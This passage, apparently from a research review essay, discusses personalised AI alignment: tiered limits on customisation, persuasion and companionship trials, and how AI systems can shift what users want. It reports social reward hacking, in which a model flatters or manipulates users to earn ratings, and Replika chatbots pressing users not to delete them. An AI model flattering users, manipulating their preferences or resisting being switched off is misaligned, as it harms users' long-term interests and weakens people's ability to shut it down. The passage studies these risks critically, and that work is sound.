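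The third pair, representation and polarisation, concerns society as a whole. Personalised models could serve many worldviews without putting one first, but they could also expose people to fewer views they don't share. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility of an echo chamber around a single user. One shared model has the opposite problem. Gârbacea cites a study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

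*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found little sign to support a related fear, that a model that knows its user could talk them into almost anything. (Hale was not involved, although Summerfield, his co-author on PRISM-X, was.) Its three experiments, with 76,977 participants, tested how well models could change UK adults' minds on political issues. The researchers personalised some models by adding the person's opinion and reasons to the prompt, and others by using personal data in training. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, a plain instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.3.

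An earlier study by Matz and colleagues did find that messages matched to people's personality or politics were more persuasive, so the question is still open. The conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied also lasted only about nine minutes, with a model that was trying to persuade people of a position. Polarisation might come from a model that simply agrees with its user for years, without trying to persuade them of anything.

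The last pair is participation and unpaid effort. Users who correct their own models gain some of the influence that crowdworkers once had, but they aren't paid, and the company benefits from their work. Kirk and colleagues worry most about minorities, who may have to do more correcting because the default suits them less. A company could spare users this effort by inferring their preferences from behaviour, but people find that less acceptable. On average, PRISM-X participants rated methods that rely on their explicit choices 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer preferences 52.

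### Three tiers of rules

If private choices can do harm, somebody has to set and maintain limits. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) reports that training a model on individual preferences can itself make it less safe. In the 2023 preprint, Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of rules, in which lower-tier rules cannot override higher ones.

- Tier One covers content that is probably illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must block it.
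- Tier Two covers rules that companies choose for themselves. Either the model's provider or a company that builds an app on the model can forbid something or require something, such as several viewpoints on a contentious question.
- Tier Three covers the user's own choices, within whatever the first two tiers allow.

Here is what happens to four requests.

| Request | Tier One: the law | Tier Two: the companies | Result for the user |
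|---|---|---|---|
| A sarcastic tone | No objection | Usually no objection, though a bank's style guide might forbid it | Sarcasm, in most apps |
| Only the case for legalising cannabis | Usually no objection | A company may require both sides | Depends on the company |
| A racist persona | Hate speech laws forbid much of it in some countries | Where the law allows it, a company may still refuse | Depends on the country, then on the company |
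| Advice on making a bomb | Forbidden | No company may allow it | Refusal |

Models can also refuse in different ways. Kirk and colleagues want them to flatly refuse most Tier One requests, while a Tier Two request might get a warning, some information or an offer of support.

The cannabis request shows how much power the tiers give to those near the top. Suppose a group that campaigns for legalisation builds a chatbot on a model whose provider requires balance. Neither the group nor its users can remove that requirement, even though nothing they want is illegal. Kirk and colleagues noticed this power and compared model providers to the app stores and hosting companies that can shape a website by refusing to carry it. They call this power both an opportunity and a threat.

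### What changed between 2023 and 2024

By the time Kirk and colleagues published the journal version, OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory, and the personalisation they had forecast was already happening. In the preprint, they had presented personalised models as better aligned with their users. In the journal version, they say explicitly that personalised alignment may not lead to results that users would, on reflection, endorse as being in their best interest, particularly when the model infers preferences from behaviour. For example, someone may regularly reward flattery but, on reflection, want a more honest adviser. This also weakens the case for personalisation as self-determination, because a model can closely follow a person's choices without serving their considered values.

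The journal version keeps the three levels but presents them as boundaries around a "zone of personalised alignment", which contains whatever the model can do that both the law and the company allow. Its discussion of limits no longer includes the preprint's test of "liberal democratic values". Kirk and colleagues write that one developer might let users align a model with far-right or far-left values, while another might permit only centrist ones.

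Kirk and colleagues also briefly discuss political philosophy. John Stuart Mill might accept personalisation that harms nobody else, and John Rawls might defend a right to political representation in a model's answers as long as it didn't threaten the stability of society. But these principles could lead to different conclusions about, say, a model that argues for only one party, and Kirk and colleagues leave the comparison for later work.

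The abstract includes the questions of what the right limits are "and who decides". The closing discussion covers the second question more fully than the first, in that lawmakers decide, then companies, then users. It omits the preprint's frank section on what could go wrong with enforcement, which is a pity because the strongest objections start there.

### Where the framework runs out

Kirk and colleagues admitted in 2023 that they had not worked out the principles for assigning content to each tier, except for content that is already illegal. That leaves the middle tier almost empty, although most real disputes would end up there.

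Gârbacea suggests setting the limits of personalisation by asking who feels its effects. Style, tone and level of detail mainly affect the user, so the user should choose them. Factual accuracy, safety information and the treatment of content that harms other people should stay the same for everyone. Value-laden subjects, emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users fall between these two groups. Personalisation is acceptable there only with safeguards, including transparency and a way for users to see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

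This helps with sarcasm and misinformation. It helps less with cannabis, because a one-sided answer mainly affects the user at first but affects others once enough voters read it. The safeguards may also be hard to combine with the method that won in PRISM-X, since nobody can read a code made of numbers and check whether it describes them fairly.

The second objection is about power. Hale and his co-authors criticise developers for setting values without public scrutiny, but their middle tier lets the same companies set limits according to their own ethics, strategy or profits. In the preprint, they assume that these companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them. Users can switch to a different company, but they have no vote on the rules of the one they use. Gârbacea would have companies set limits through open deliberation that people can contest. This fits the rest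 of Hale and his co-authors' work better than company discretion does, though somebody would have to decide who takes part.

Because the top tier is based on law, its "immutable" rules vary between countries, as the racist persona shows. A government could also ban criticism of itself, and a provider that followed Tier One literally would have to enforce the ban against every user in the country. The journal version mentions supranational rights frameworks alongside national law, which might offer some protection, but Kirk and colleagues don't say which should take precedence when they conflict.

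Finally, the arrangement assumes that a company controls the user's access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further. Kirk and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, when Meta's LLaMA had just appeared, and PRISM-X shows what a research team can do with one of its successors and a few thousand conversations. A person who uses such a model to threaten somebody is still breaking the law, so part of Tier One still applies. But a user with enough skill can remove the restrictions that the developer trained into the model, and then nobody can enforce Tier Two.

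## When the AI changes what its user wants

In a February 2025 essay, Kirk, Hale and colleagues argue that a lasting relationship with an AI system changes both what a person wants and how that person judges the system, so the target of alignment changes too. Hale and his co-authors had until then mostly treated preferences as something a developer could collect. They had warned about dependency and humanlike models, and had conceded that people may rate answers short-sightedly, but in this essay the change in the user is the main subject.

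### Why the target moves

When a model is trained on a person's feedback, that person has the goals the model should meet (the reward function) and tells the developer whether it is meeting them (the reward signal). Researchers usually assume that these goals exist before the person meets the AI and stay the same afterwards. Kirk and colleagues think this assumption fails once the user feels close to the system. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and may want to please them, so a relationship with the AI can change a user's goals and make the user judge it more leniently.

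An AI doesn't have to feel anything for its user to become attached to it. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The essay predicts stronger attachments to systems that remember their users and carry out tasks for them, because such systems are harder to replace.

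The essay is about conflicts within one person, rather than the conflicts between people that PRISM covered. Someone may want a cigarette now and also want to have quit by next year, and an AI they talk to every day may affect which desire they act on.

*Socioaffective alignment* means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other socially and emotionally. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) uses the term but lists how to measure socioaffective alignment as an open question.

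The corresponding failure is *social reward hacking*. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues to shape the user's preferences or perceptions in ways that bring short-term reward but harm the user's long-term well-being. The reward might be a high rating, a longer conversation or more personal information. This can happen without anyone intending it, which makes it hard to notice. Kirk and colleagues also include emotional pressure not to leave. For example, chatbots from the companion app Replika have urged users not to delete them. Such pressure is also a safety problem, because people need to be able to switch a system off.

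### A toy example: ten ideas for a shop

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI model about ten business ideas over a year and tries every idea the model praises. Three of the ten would earn £1,000 each, and the other seven would lose £1,000 each. The shopkeeper rates the model's praise at 90 out of 100 and its criticism at 50.

| | Ideas praised | Average rating | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
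| Candid model | 3 | 62 | £3,000 gained |
| Flattering model | 10 | 90 | £4,000 lost |

Training on these ratings would favour flattery. But the shopkeeper's goals haven't changed yet, so the developer could easily fix this by asking for the ratings at the end of the year, when the accounts are ready.

Now suppose that a year of praise changes the shopkeeper, who comes to see the model as a shrewd friend, blames the losses on bad luck and finds criticism cold. The late ratings then also favour flattery, so the remedy fails. The essay adds this second stage to the familiar complaint that ratings are short-sighted.

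There is evidence for the first stage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This doesn't show that Claude had changed anyone's preferences because, as Sharma and colleagues note, some people may simply like to defer.

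### Three dilemmas

Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas and link each to a need that psychologists consider basic to well-being.

The need for *competence*, or mastering things, is at stake when a person's present and future selves want different things. An AI that writes a student's assignment satisfies the student now, but one that makes the student struggle with it may do more good in the long run. The essay suggests that designers could deliberately add some friction so that people don't lose skills they care about.

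*Autonomy* means making choices that are authentically one's own. An assistant can protect it by filtering information that would otherwise overwhelm the user, but if it filters everything, it also shapes what the user comes to want. The dilemma is how to separate the user's own choices from the system's influence.

The last dilemma is between AI companionship and human ties, and concerns *relatedness*, the need to belong. A companion that is always available can relieve loneliness. It may also make friends seem like hard work by comparison, since friends disagree and have needs of their own. Lonely people tend to become more attached to AI, so they risk a cycle of relying on it more and seeing other people less.

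### Four weeks with a friendlier model

The essay criticised most research on how people respond to computers for relying on single sessions. Ten months later, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reported a much longer trial. Hale is joint last author with Vidgen and Summerfield.

The team recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census, to talk to a version of Meta's Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The researchers controlled how friendly the model was with a *steering vector*, a trained pattern of numbers that made the model seek a relationship when they added it to the model's internal representation of text and avoid one when they subtracted it. Varying the amount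 gave five versions, from one that was cold and formal to a very warm one that joked, displayed emotion and claimed to have lived experience.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had just one session and answered more questions about a month later.

The results separate liking an experience from wanting more of it, a distinction that comes from research on addiction.

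- **Liking:** in the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging out of 100 than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points.
- **Wanting:** people who used the relationship-seeking versions were about six points sadder when each week's conversations ended. At the end of the month, they were also about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.
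- **Well-being:** four weeks with a relationship-seeking version made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health.

About 23% of all participants came to like the AI less while wanting it more. The team estimates that one extra person would follow this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects. In warmth, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unsteered Llama to that version.

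This is good evidence for the essay's central claim, since random assignment to a friendlier model changed what people said they wanted from AI. They also saw the model as more of a friend and less of a tool, though they didn't find it any more helpful. But the trial doesn't test social reward hacking itself, because the researchers set the model's warmth, so no model learned from participants' ratings to exploit them, and nobody measured whether people made worse decisions. Steering also made the model more sycophantic, so the effects of warmth and flattery are hard to separate. The team measured people's intentions on the last day, so the new wish for companionship may have faded soon afterwards.

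### Five days of relationship advice

Memory made little difference in the four-week trial, which fits poorly with the prediction that personalisation would deepen relationships. Akbulut and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes the essay's co-author Gabriel, tested personalisation more directly. In their trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long survey.

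In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more useful and competent, and said their conversations had become more intimate. Personalisation didn't measurably speed up any of this, but it made people in both personalised groups less willing to take the chatbot's advice at first. Those whose chatbot had a memory may also have disclosed more personal details without noticing, since the number of such details in their messages rose faster but their own reports of intimacy didn't.

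The trial is also relevant to the dilemma about human ties, because by the end participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants had become less comfortable asking people, except that the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts did not fall. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

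The comparison between groups is solid, but the evidence about repeated exposure is weaker. Every group used a chatbot, so some of the change over the week could have come from participants getting used to the study. Both trials also personalised their models by adding text to the prompt, the method that did worst in PRISM-X. Neither trial tested a model trained on one person's feedback or an agent that manages part of someone's life.

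### Which version of a person should count?

If an AI can change what people want, somebody has to decide which of their preferences to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses an imaginary user called Bob to show how hard this is. An AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this now, and scores the first theory at −100. Once converted, he scores each later one at +100. After three steps his total is positive, so a system that maximises Bob's total score will convert him.

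| Whose judgement counts | What the AI does | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him | He objected at the start |
| Bob at the end | Converts him | Any influence is acceptable if it works |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Every possible Bob must agree | Nothing | The AI is no use to him |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules, and each one either allowed influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be practical. They also point out that you can't tell from the mathematics whether a change is legitimate. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with opera, which Bob hates at first and later loves, the influence could be good even though the numbers were the same.

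Other researchers have suggested tests, such as the one in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. That might catch a sudden conversion, but it could also flag a good teacher, who can change a pupil a great deal, and miss a manipulator who works slowly enough to stay within the limit.

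Regret is a more natural test because the person affected makes the judgment. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' data sent messages the AI had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most users who adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed no regret. The test is therefore least reliable for people whose minds have changed most, like the shopkeeper who blames bad luck.

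Kirk and colleagues admit it is hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. They want systems that help users notice patterns they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This goal is sensible, but it relies on the user's reflection, which the AI may also have influenced.

### The risk of paternalism

An AI that ignores its user's requests in favour of what the user would want on reflection could become paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system may resist a person's stated preferences, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to say what a good life is. Denton, Davani and their colleagues at Google want training to take account of long-term well-being, but they acknowledge in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that ideas of well-being differ between cultures. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are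 optimising, over what period and by which values.

The best answer so far is to let users choose. The essay proposes that an AI try to change someone's behaviour only if that person wants it to. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for well-being, proposes that users choose how much a model challenges them, see its reasons and switch the setting off whenever they like. It concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people. That is a real drawback, but leaving the model alone isn't neutral either, because a model trained on quick ratings already steers people towards whatever earns high ratings.

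User choice helps most when people can foresee the problem. The shopkeeper might well choose candour in January, but would still be free to change the setting back to flattery by December.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment. They argue that people build their preferences from deeper values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone but does not settle it. When people change their minds because they have learned something, an AI could aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But people also change through drift, or by adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment. In those cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, and facts about what the person prefers cannot settle which set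 the AI should follow.

They propose aligning an AI with the standards of its role instead. For a general assistant, the standard is an ideal assistant who respects the user's values, doesn't manipulate them, leaves hard choices to them and won't harm others on request. The assistant still has to learn what each user likes, but the user's ratings no longer define good assistance. In the shop example, a good assistant would explain why seven of the ideas were likely to fail and leave the decision to the shopkeeper, even if this earned a rating of 50.

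This handles flattery better than any rule about which version of the shopkeeper to obey. It also requires what Hale and his co-authors called prescriptive feedback, so somebody has to define a good assistant. Tan and colleagues say everyone with a stake should negotiate that definition.

Such standards may be steadier than one person's moods, but they can also change. After five days of conversations, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' trial found it more acceptable than before to seek care and friendship from a chatbot and to tell it intimate things. If using AI changes what people think an assistant should be, the influence that people are trying to regulate will already have affected them when they negotiate the standard.
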